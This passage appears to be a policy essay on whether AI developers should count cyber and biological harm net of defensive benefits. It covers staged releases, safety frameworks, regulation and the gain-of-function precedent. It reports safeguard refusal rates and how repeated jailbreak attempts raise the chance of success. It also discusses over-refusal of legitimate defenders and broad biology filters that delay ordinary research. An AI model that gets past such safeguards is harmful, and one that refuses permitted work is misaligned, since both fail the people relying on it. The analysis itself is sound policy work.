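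Developers can also release a model to everyone while reserving its most dangerous functions for a few. OpenAI planned to do this with Astra, the first model to receive its highest rating for cyber capabilities, "critical". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) proposed a general release with strong safeguards, with access for advanced security work going first to a small group of testers and later to Daybreak Blue. Fortune (2026) reported that the testers include the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name them.

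Such a release can result in less expected harm than restricted access alone. In the earlier example, suppose vetted defenders get the full model and everyone else gets a version whose safeguards block 80% of the attackers' uplift and a quarter of the benefit to unvetted defenders. Expected harm is about 77 units, compared with 80 when only vetted defenders have the model. If the safeguards block only 42% of the uplift, close to the average that Anterola and colleagues assume for filtered public access, expected harm is about 87 units. The mixed release results in less harm than vetted access only if the safeguards block at least about two-thirds of the uplift.

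Public evidence isn't enough to tell whether Astra's safeguards are that good. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor refused 59%. The remaining 8.5% isn't comparable with the 1.5% exposure target, because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. But monitoring might get the account closed before the tenth attempt, and getting an answer is only one step in an attack.

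A net estimate also needs the rate at which the model refuses legitimate defenders, not just the rate at which it refuses attackers. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it intended in the long run, and acknowledged that they could block legitimate defensive work. Its announcement gives no rate for these wrongful refusals. A developer that claims credit for helping unvetted defenders should publish both rates, measured on the same version of the model.

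In November 2026 OpenAI released a more specialised version of Astra, which its *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes as a model for finding exploitable flaws and developing fixes. At first only selected customers of Daybreak Red, the tier for authorised attacks, could use it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. Any fixes those customers make are a benefit of the restricted release and should not be counted in defence of the public version of Astra.

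### Preventing harm the model made possible

Another objection is that a developer deserves no credit for preventing attacks that its own model enabled. On this view, preventing them reduces the harm the model causes but doesn't make the public safer than it would be without the model.

In the example where everyone uses the model, defenders prevent 45 units of harm. About 13 of these come from the 40 units that attackers would have added, and the other 32 come from ordinary attacks that would have happened without the model. Subtracting only the 32 from the 40 gives a net harm of 8, which is wrong because defenders also prevented 13 of those 40. The correct net harm is the 27 units of added harm that remain minus the 32 units of ordinary harm prevented, or −5.

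So the arithmetic is correct as long as self-created harm appears on both sides or on neither. The objection does apply to a developer who advertises 45 units of prevented harm without mentioning the 40. It also applies to a developer who could have restricted access, since then nobody would have needed to prevent the 13 units.

A hospital that buys AI security just to remain as safe as it was has gained nothing, and the cost belongs in C, the term for defence spending, even if the hospital suffers no attacks. The developer may meanwhile profit from the threat. Surnow describes Anthropic as both the largest threat to cybersecurity and the main provider of the solution, and links the company's rising valuation to this position. The rising valuation is a reason to want independent estimates of the benefit, though it doesn't show that Anthropic acted in bad faith.

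It can be hard to tell which of the harms a model helps prevent are harms it made possible. IBTimes Australia reports that GPT-6 Cyber helped develop exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and that 588 of them were previously unknown. Criminals without AI might never have found most of the 588. If only OpenAI's models could find them, fixing them mainly protects people from misuse of OpenAI's models. If a rival's open-weight model could find them too, the fixes also protect people from misuse of that model, and OpenAI can fairly claim credit for that protection.

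### Repairs that depend on other people's work

A developer's credit should also be limited because other people have to finish the work. OpenAI's Defense Factory tool, part of Daybreak, drafts fixes, but engineers still review and test each one before adding it to the software (Help Net Security, *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes*, 2026).

Finding the flaws can also take a lot of human work. Cloudflare found that pointing a model at a large codebase covered only a fraction of a percent of it, according to R&D World. Its engineers built an eight-stage system in which about fifty narrowly focused agents search in parallel and another agent, running on a different model, tries to disprove each finding. Mozilla also regards the system around its model as the lasting asset, because it can put a better model into it later. Comparing Cloudflare before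 and after it got Mythos would attribute the benefits of the engineers' system to the model too.

A benefit can still be real when it depends on other people's work. Attacks also depend on other people, since a criminal has to choose a victim, run the exploit and collect the money, yet a gross estimate attributes the whole increase in harm to AI. If a developer is responsible for attacks that would not have happened without its model, it should also receive credit for repairs that would not have happened without the model.

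That test requires knowing what the engineers would have done instead. Suppose maintainers fix 50 flaws that a model reported, but this leaves them no time for 30 others they would otherwise have fixed. If all the flaws are equally dangerous, the model deserves credit for a net 20 fixes. A developer that also supplies money or staff can claim more, because it adds to the time available for fixing flaws. The developer must count only completed work, since an unpaid maintainer may never get to a report, whereas criminals have a profit motive to finish an attack.

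Public accounts often don't distinguish between these stages. For the Linux flaws, The Vanguard USA cites one report that maintainers had patched all of them and another that OpenAI had prepared patches for 948 potential issues. IBTimes Australia says OpenAI disclosed 304 critical findings along with proposed patches. These reports could describe different stages of the same work.

In one clearer case, Poland's national response team, CERT Polska, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in software for MikroTik's network equipment. OpenAI reports that researchers directed the search and tested the findings on real devices. It also reports that MikroTik released fixes, and that CERT Polska confirmed the fixes stopped attacks it had already observed. This is better evidence of prevented harm than a count of flaws, because attackers were active. The models' share of the credit depends on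 how much later the researchers would have found the flaws without them.

### When several developers claim the same repair

Defenders often use more than one company's model. IBM, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks are in both Project Glasswing and OpenAI's partner programme. The curl project receives reports from Anthropic's scanner and has joined Patch the Planet. If Anthropic and OpenAI each took credit for every flaw that these organisations fixed with AI, each repair would be counted twice.

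A review by ENISA and CERT-EU, the response team for the EU's institutions, shows how the same benefit could be counted more than once. The review used several frontier models to examine 27 software projects. Maintainers assessed 88 potential issues and confirmed 95% of them, or about 84. OpenAI cites this result and states that it covers all the models tested. But if three developers each added the 84 flaws to their own totals, the combined total would count them as 252.

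Counting each repair once is enough for an estimate of AI's overall effect, but dividing the credit between developers is harder. If two developers' models would each have found the same flaw, removing only one model changes nothing, so each developer's marginal credit is zero. Removing both leaves the flaw open, so their joint credit is one repair. Shapley values would give each developer half the credit.

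The right figure depends on the decision. A developer deciding whether to withdraw its model while the other remains available should count none of the repair's benefit, but a government considering a rule for both models should count all of it. The same applies to the harm from an attack that criminals could have carried out with either model. A company that claims half the benefit of a shared repair should therefore accept half the harm of a shared attack. A company that denies responsibility for an attack because a rival's model would have served equally well should also give up its claim to the repair.

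## Why safety thresholds usually count harm gross, and the case for net

Most AI companies decide which safeguards a model needs by looking at what it would let an attacker do. Their thresholds count harm gross, so a model that gives attackers enough help requires the safeguards even if it also helps defenders. Several of these companies do weigh benefits, but later, when they decide whether and how to release the model.

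The line between the two stages is not always clear. In the 2024 Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the leading companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", as quoted by Anterola and colleagues. A filter that refuses dangerous requests is a mitigation, but a programme that gives hospitals free AI to repair their software is harder to classify. Calling the programme a mitigation lowers the measured risk and makes the threshold partly net, while calling it a benefit leaves the measured risk unchanged and affects only the release decision. A company that did both would count the programme twice, once in the measured risk and again in the release decision.

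### What Anthropic changed

In version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2024) set a threshold for AI that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It required stronger safeguards at that point because many more people could cause such damage, and because there was "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities". The second reason is a net argument, since the case for safeguards would have been weaker if Anthropic had expected better vaccines or detection to offset the added danger.

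Anthropic applied the same reasoning to cybersecurity. It listed sophisticated destructive cyberattacks as a capability to investigate but set no threshold, partly because defenders' use of similar capabilities might make stricter safeguards unnecessary. Defensive benefits therefore influenced which thresholds Anthropic set, but whether a model crossed a threshold depended only on its capabilities.

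Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, omits the sentence about an offsetting improvement, and nothing about defence replaces it in the thresholds. The policy now has thresholds for known and novel chemical or biological weapons, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and for automated research, but none for cyberattacks. Anthropic removed that category in February 2026 without explaining why, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI. They suggest that the company may no longer think cyberattacks likely to be catastrophic. Anthropic still assesses cyber offence, but under a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to meet its legal obligations.

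Anthropic now weighs benefits in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. It has to estimate the absolute risk that remains from each threat after its mitigations, then explain whether the benefits justify the risks it has identified. It also promises to say when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the total risk given competitors' models. If the argument that a model adds little risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the report.

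The benefits in these reports are much broader than defence. The first, which Anthropic published in February 2026, has a section on the benefits of Anthropic being a frontier company, such as informing the world about AI. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the August edition, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz lists the benefits it claims, which include Project Glasswing, Anthropic's support for safety laws, and its work on the character of its models. Anthropic concludes that its continued development passes a cost-benefit test. Someone who accepts the claim about Glasswing but not the claims about Anthropic's good example cannot tell from such a list whether the conclusion still holds.

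### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft

OpenAI's thresholds count harm gross. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model reaches the "High" level in cybersecurity if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. It reaches "Critical" if it can develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. A defender could use either ability to find and fix the same flaws, but that would not change the model's level. OpenAI also requires the harms it tracks to be "net new", meaning that people could not have caused them with the tools of about 2021. This requirement does not subtract benefits from harms. OpenAI considers defenders mainly when deciding who gets access.

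Google DeepMind's wording is more ambiguous. Its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 sets the cyber threshold at enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues class this as a threshold based on outcomes, measured against a world without generative AI. An analyst who lets only attackers use AI would calculate gross harm, while one who includes defenders, who would also have it, would calculate something close to net harm. The emphasis on uplift to attackers makes the gross reading more natural, but the wording allows either. Anterola and colleagues also point out that one model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold.

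Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, starts from catastrophic outcomes and works back to the scenarios that could produce them. The highest risk level applies to a model that would uniquely enable such a scenario, and defensive benefits are not part of that test, though Meta says it considers both benefits and risks when deciding how to develop and deploy a model. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, from the same month, begins with capability tests but then allows for social and institutional factors that affect whether harm occurs. Well-prepared defenders could be one such factor, so Microsoft could count some defence before it assigns a risk level.

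| Company and date of policy | What triggers stronger safeguards | Where defensive benefits can count |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Capability or usage | Release decision |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Capability | Mainly through who gets access |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Uplift that adds severe expected harm | Unclear; the threshold allows a net reading |
| Meta, February 2025 | Contribution to a catastrophic scenario | Release decision |
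| Microsoft, February 2025 | Capability, adjusted for outside factors | Possibly in the risk level |

None of the five gives a formula for subtracting defensive benefits.

### European and Californian rules

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, which leaves out benefits. The safety and security chapter of the EU's general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, requires developers of the most capable models to define in advance what level of risk they will accept, usually in tiers based on capability, and to go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. But the code includes the offence-defence balance among the sources of risk that developers should consider. A developer could therefore argue that AI-equipped defenders make a successful cyberattack less likely. It would have a much weaker basis for subtracting the lives its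 model saves through cancer research.

California's SB 53 is closer to a purely gross rule. It covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Defensive benefits count only if they make such an incident less likely or less severe, so preventing fraud elsewhere would not offset a model's contribution to a $2 billion disaster.

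However, the law lets developers write their own safety frameworks and define their own thresholds. According to Anterola and colleagues, SB 53 penalises a developer for failing to follow its own framework, not for missing a shared minimum. A company that openly adopted a net threshold and applied it consistently might therefore comply.

### Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung on limits and benefits

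Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies first define risk thresholds, which limit the probability and severity of harm, then use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. Their reason is that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the only basis for a release decision. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to find reasons to approve a model it already wants to sell.

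In this scheme, benefits affect how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a regulator would tolerate 10 units of expected harm a year from a technology with no benefits, but raises the limit to 30 for AI because defenders who use it prevent 20. A model with a gross harm of 45 should fail. If the developer subtracts the same 20 units and reports a net harm of 25, the model passes, but only because the developer has counted a benefit that the limit already includes.

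The regulator can avoid the double counting by keeping the limit at 10 and letting developers subtract the benefit. The model still fails, since 25 is more than 10. The two methods give the same answer when the benefit is what the regulator assumed, but they can differ when it varies from release to release. A fixed limit of 30 treats a developer who spends months helping hospitals patch their systems the same as one who does nothing. The net method distinguishes between them, but it requires an estimate of the defensive benefit for each release, which is the kind of estimate Koessler and colleagues are reluctant to rely on.

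### A certain saving against a rare disaster

Suppose a model saves $1 billion a year for certain by preventing fraud, but also creates a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss from attacks is $1 billion a year, so the expected net harm is zero. But a year with an attack leaves the world $999 billion worse off, and the chance of at least one attack in a decade is about 1%. Many people would refuse that exchange, and they couldn't see the risk from the net figure alone.

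Under some safety rules, too, savings on small losses could not offset the risk of a large one. Dutch guidance on hazardous industrial plants has used a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents that kill ten or more people, and 1 in 10 million for those that kill a hundred or more. When the number of deaths rises tenfold, the permitted probability falls a hundredfold, so the rule allows only a tenth as many expected deaths from the larger accident.

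How much weight a rare disaster deserves beyond its average harm depends on who bears it. A common model of risk aversion assumes that losing 1% of one's income hurts equally at any income. If everyone in the world shared the saving and the loss in proportion to income, the $1 trillion loss would be less than 1% of yearly output. The gamble would then be worse than no gamble by the equivalent of about $5 million a year, which is tiny beside the $1 billion saving. If both fell on one country with a yearly output of $2 trillion, the disaster would cost it half its income, and the gamble would be worse by the equivalent of about $390 million a year. The difference would be greater still for the residents of one city. These figures also leave out the deaths in a pandemic, which no later saving reverses.

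So the objection is strongest for losses that are concentrated or irreversible. Even there, it doesn't justify ignoring defence, because defence can reduce the chance of the disaster. Suppose the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar attack is 2 in 1,000 without AI, 3 in 1,000 if only attackers have AI, and 1.5 in 1,000 if defenders have it too. A gross estimate counts a rise of 1 in 1,000, but the net effect is a fall of 0.5 in 1,000. A rule that blocked the model because of the gross estimate would leave people at greater risk of the attack it was meant to prevent.

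An estimate can subtract defensive benefits from harms separately for each size of loss. Better backups that would stop a destructive worm reduce the estimated risk from the worm, and blocked phishing emails reduce the estimated harm from phishing. But almost all the evidence about defence comes from small, frequent attacks, and it may be a poor guide to the rare, large ones, where the estimate matters most.

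### When the people who gain are not the people harmed

Suppose AI prevents $500 million of fraud a year, which saves 10 million bank customers $50 each. It also enables ransomware attacks that cost 40 hospitals $10 million each, or $400 million. The net saving is $100 million. A levy of $45 on each customer would raise $450 million, enough to repay the hospitals in full, and every customer would still be $5 better off.

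Economists call a change like this a Kaldor-Hicks improvement, meaning that the winners could compensate the losers and still be ahead, even if they never pay. Without a levy, the customers keep their $50 and the hospitals bear the whole loss. No levy can compensate a patient who died because an ambulance had to go elsewhere. A company that reports only the $100 million saving has in effect decided, without asking the hospitals, that the saving justifies their losses.

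A gross threshold also helps some people and harms others. If it keeps the model away from the banks, 10 million people each lose $50 to fraud that the banks could have stopped with it. These people are harder to identify than the hospitals, and their losses are unlikely to make the news, but those losses are equally real, and the people bearing them never agreed to do so.

Whether the two groups have equal claims depends partly on whether it is worse to contribute to a harm than to fail to prevent one. Many people think it is. On that view, a developer whose model helps criminals close a hospital has done something worse than one who withholds a fraud filter, and a simple subtraction is wrong even if every figure is correct. Others would reply that the criminals are responsible for the attack, or that only the outcome matters to the victims. A government has less reason than a company to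 rely on this distinction, because it has a duty to protect both groups.

Neither position requires a government to leave the losses with those who suffer them. The government could make the companies that profit from a model pay for hospitals' security, or delay public access until the hospitals have patched their systems. Anthropic (2026) proposes a related division in its Advanced AI Framework, a set of policy recommendations from June. One part covers the obligations of AI developers, and the other covers public and private investment to make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out. This separation makes it harder for a developer to treat defences that others pay for as a substitute for its own safeguards.

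### Weak evidence on both sides

Companies can test a model's capability before release by having it attack the same simulated network several times and counting how often it succeeds. Anterola and colleagues propose applying extra safeguards once a model with a fixed computing budget can complete a 32-step simulated attack at a rate statistically distinguishable from zero. They argue that this trigger would stand even if their dollar estimates of harm changed.

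Nobody has a comparable test for defensive benefits. In its first annual Public Benefit Report, Anthropic (2026) claims that defenders used Claude to find more than 33,000 critical- and high-severity flaws in widely used software "before attackers could exploit them". This figure counts flaws, not prevented attacks. As the evidence from Glasswing showed, attackers would probably never have exploited most of these flaws, at least with their existing tools, and maintainers often rate flaws as less severe than Claude does. A threshold that used such a count to measure prevented harm would be far too lenient.

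But estimating gross harm also takes much more than a capability test. The test itself is imprecise, since a model that completes the simulated attack in two of ten attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The analyst also has to estimate how many people will try the attack, how real defenders will respond, and how much damage will follow. Each of these can be as uncertain as the defensive benefit.

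Anthropic's August Risk Report shows how wide the range can be. As Mowshowitz recounts, Anthropic considers whether a well-resourced group could use AI to develop a pathogen much worse than the one that caused COVID-19. It puts the chance that each such group tries at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that somebody then uses or accidentally releases the weapon at 5% to 20% a decade. Its overall estimates run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. If the event would cost $20 trillion, the expected loss is between $100 million and $40 billion a year. Mowshowitz thinks even the top of the range may be too low, since a model that is wrong about the steps will also be wrong about its upper limit.

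It is inconsistent to accept a harm estimate with a 400-fold range but set the defensive benefit at zero because the evidence for it is poor. Zero is also an estimate, and usually a wrong one. If a defence is equally likely to prevent $20 billion of harm or none, its expected benefit is $10 billion.

A cautious regulator may want a pessimistic estimate instead of an average one, but that estimate can still include defensive benefits. Suppose gross harm is most likely 40 units, with a 90% range of 10 to 70, and the defensive benefit is most likely 30, with a 90% range of 0 to 60. The table shows three ways to calculate a pessimistic net figure, assuming both quantities are normally distributed.

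| Method | Pessimistic net harm |
|---|---|
| High estimate of harm minus low estimate of benefit | 70 |
| 95th percentile, if harm and benefit vary independently | 52 |
| 95th percentile, if they tend to be high or low together (correlation 0.8) | 29 |

The first method assumes that two unlikely errors always occur together. The last method may be more accurate when harm and benefit both depend mainly on how capable the model is, because a model that finds more flaws for attackers also finds more for defenders. But harm and benefit can also move in opposite directions. If users install patches more slowly than expected, for example, harm rises and the benefit falls, so the pessimistic figure is higher than 52. An analyst who subtracts a benefit has to state which relationship the estimate assumes.

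### The incentive to overstate benefits

A developer earns money from releasing a model, so it has a reason to exaggerate how much good the release will do. Mowshowitz raises this objection to the cost-benefit test in Anthropic's Risk Report, arguing that a company cannot be objective about whether its own existence is good for the world. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that AI companies have little incentive to be honest about the risks (Axios, *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns*, 2026).

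Netting can let a developer pass a safety threshold with a smaller misstatement. Suppose the limit is 10 units, the true gross harm is 60 and the true defensive benefit is 45, so net harm is 15. Under a gross threshold, the developer would have to understate harm by five-sixths to pass, which outsiders would probably notice. Under a net threshold, it would only have to claim a benefit of 50 instead of 45. That 11% error is well within the uncertainty of any current estimate, so it might not be deliberate.

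Under gross thresholds, though, developers still have an incentive to skew the measurement of harm. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because the old version discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a threshold, which would have triggered costly safeguards or even a pause. An exception for cases where competitors lacked similar safeguards would also have given the company a reason to argue that its own model added little risk. Developers may also have reasons to overstate danger. Axios mentions the long-running accusation that AI leaders encourage fears of rogue AI so that regulation will favour them.

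Outside checks would help with both kinds of distortion, but they are currently limited, and Williams and Freund describe Anthropic as largely "grading its own homework". Anthropic's policy requires external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and also leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review of all or part of any report, but that review may be private. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's section on risks from automated research, but not its section on benefits.

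A regulator could respond by giving credit only for benefits that outsiders have verified. In the example, if auditors could confirm only 20 of the 45 units of benefit, the developer would report a net harm of 40 and fail. It would then have a reason to pay for better measurement, and for getting patches installed as well as finding flaws. A gross threshold gives it no such reason, because helping defenders doesn't change the result. This is one of the better arguments for netting, but it depends on auditors who are competent and independent of the developer.

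### When a gross threshold delays a defence

A threshold that ignores defensive benefits can keep a useful model from people who need it. Writing about regulation in general, Amodei observes that rules which make products safer can also reduce their benefits, and that regulators often lack the information to judge the trade-off. Suppose releasing a model publicly would add 6 units of harm a month through attackers and prevent 8 through defenders. If the model crosses a gross threshold and the developer needs four months to build the required safeguards, total harm over those months will be 8 units higher than if the model had been released immediately.

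How much harm the four-month wait causes depends on whether defenders can use the model during it. If the threshold applies only to public release, the developer can give the model to vetted defenders in the meantime. If they prevent 3 units of ordinary harm a month without helping attackers, their use would reduce harm by 12 units compared with not using the model at all, more than the 8-unit reduction from public release. A gross threshold on public access can therefore be a good rule even when public release would reduce harm on net. A gross threshold that stops all use is much harder to justify, because it also keeps the model from defenders.

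Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). A developer can keep giving selected defenders access during such a pause, but other organisations that would have relied on the public version are left out.

At least in principle, gross thresholds hinder defenders less in biology than in cybersecurity, because developers can more easily exempt them from restrictions. Relatively few laboratories design vaccines, and a developer can check who they are. Anthropic's policy allows exemptions from some of its biological filters for trusted users. But millions of organisations need to repair software, and many would never apply for special access.

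Even in biology, the filters affect more people than the exemptions cover. Mowshowitz describes the filters on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model as "draconian" and covering everything biological. A researcher who studies an ordinary infection may not seek an exemption and may work without the model instead. Nobody has measured how much medical work this delays, and a gross estimate counts the delay as zero.

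### The precedent of gain-of-function research

Biologists faced a similar choice over gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The most disputed experiments made viruses spread more easily between mammals. Supporters hoped to learn which natural viruses might start a pandemic, while critics feared that a modified virus would escape and start one. In October 2014, the US government paused funding for such work on the influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The National Institutes of Health then commissioned a risk and benefit analysis from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, to inform a federal advisory board.

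Gryphon's report, completed in 2016, assessed the risks at least partly in numbers but described the benefits only in words. For laboratory accidents, it modelled the chain from an infected worker or an escaped virus through local spread to a global outbreak, and estimated how modifying a virus would change the expected number of deaths. Its assessment of deliberate misuse was partly numerical. For the benefits, it examined what the research could contribute to surveillance, vaccines and drugs, and whether safer methods could provide the same knowledge.

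Gryphon could not subtract the benefits from the risks because it had quantified only one of them, and it left the comparison to the advisory board. In May 2016 the board concluded that a small part of the research carried risks serious enough to need extra review before funding. It recommended that reviewers approve such a project only if its potential benefits justified the risks and no safer method would answer the same question equally well. The second condition resembles the argument that a developer should not take credit for a benefit it could have achieved with restricted access.

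Much of the criticism was about how Gryphon expressed risk. Gryphon mainly reported relative risks, such as how much more dangerous a modified strain was than an unmodified one, because it found too little data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes. Critics, including the biosecurity analyst Lynn Klotz, wanted absolute figures. A government that knows only that one experiment is ten times as risky as another can't judge whether either is acceptable.

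Absolute estimates of the harm were available, but they differed by many orders of magnitude. In 2014, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that one year of work on a virulent, transmissible influenza virus in a single high-containment laboratory would cause between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths. Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory had done some of the disputed experiments, replied with a far lower estimate. With the harm this uncertain, no plausible estimate of the benefits could have shown which was larger.

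The benefit assessment had a different weakness. It relied partly on interviews with scientists, some of whom did the research in question. Those researchers best understood how the work could be used, but they also had the most to gain from its approval. An AI company is in a similar position when it describes the value of its own models.

### One net figure or two separate ones

Gryphon's analysis and Anthropic's Risk Reports both keep risks and benefits separate. A small net figure can hide a large risk and a large benefit, both uncertain, as in the first worked example. A regulator who sees both figures can treat such a model with more caution. Separate figures also let readers reject a doubtful benefit without rebuilding the whole estimate.

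When risks and benefits are reported separately, somebody still has to weigh them, and the reasons for the decision may stay hidden. When Anthropic concludes that its benefits justify its risks, it must have compared them somehow. Publishing the subtraction would open that comparison to criticism, because readers could see how many prevented frauds the company had counted as equal to one death. With separate lists, the company can reach either conclusion from the same evidence.

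Reporting harms and benefits separately can also favour whichever side has numbers. Readers may give a precise-looking estimate of harm more weight than a paragraph about vaccines, even if the estimate is mostly guesswork. They may instead give the benefits too much weight when a company reports an exact count of repaired flaws beside a vague statement that catastrophic risk is low.

These problems are smaller if the two figures use the same unit, period, baseline and release condition. An estimate for one pathway might then look like this, with invented numbers.

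| | Frequent attacks | Attacks costing over $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Gross harm, million dollars a year | 400 | 60 |
| Defensive benefit, million dollars a year | 500 | 10 |
| Share of that benefit verified by outsiders | 60% | 0% |
| Net harm, million dollars a year | −100 | 50 |
| Net harm, verified benefits only | 100 | 60 |

The net total is −50 million dollars, a small improvement. But the model makes large attacks worse, and the improvement in frequent attacks disappears if only verified benefits count. A regulator with a separate limit for large attacks could apply it to the right-hand column, regardless of the total. A second table could split the same amounts among large companies, small firms and hospitals.

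Such a table would take more work to produce than a capability test, and most of its cells would be rough estimates. Capability thresholds would still trigger safeguards, because a developer can test capabilities before release but can measure most defensive benefits only afterwards. The developer could then fill in the defensive rows as evidence arrived and revise its release conditions accordingly.
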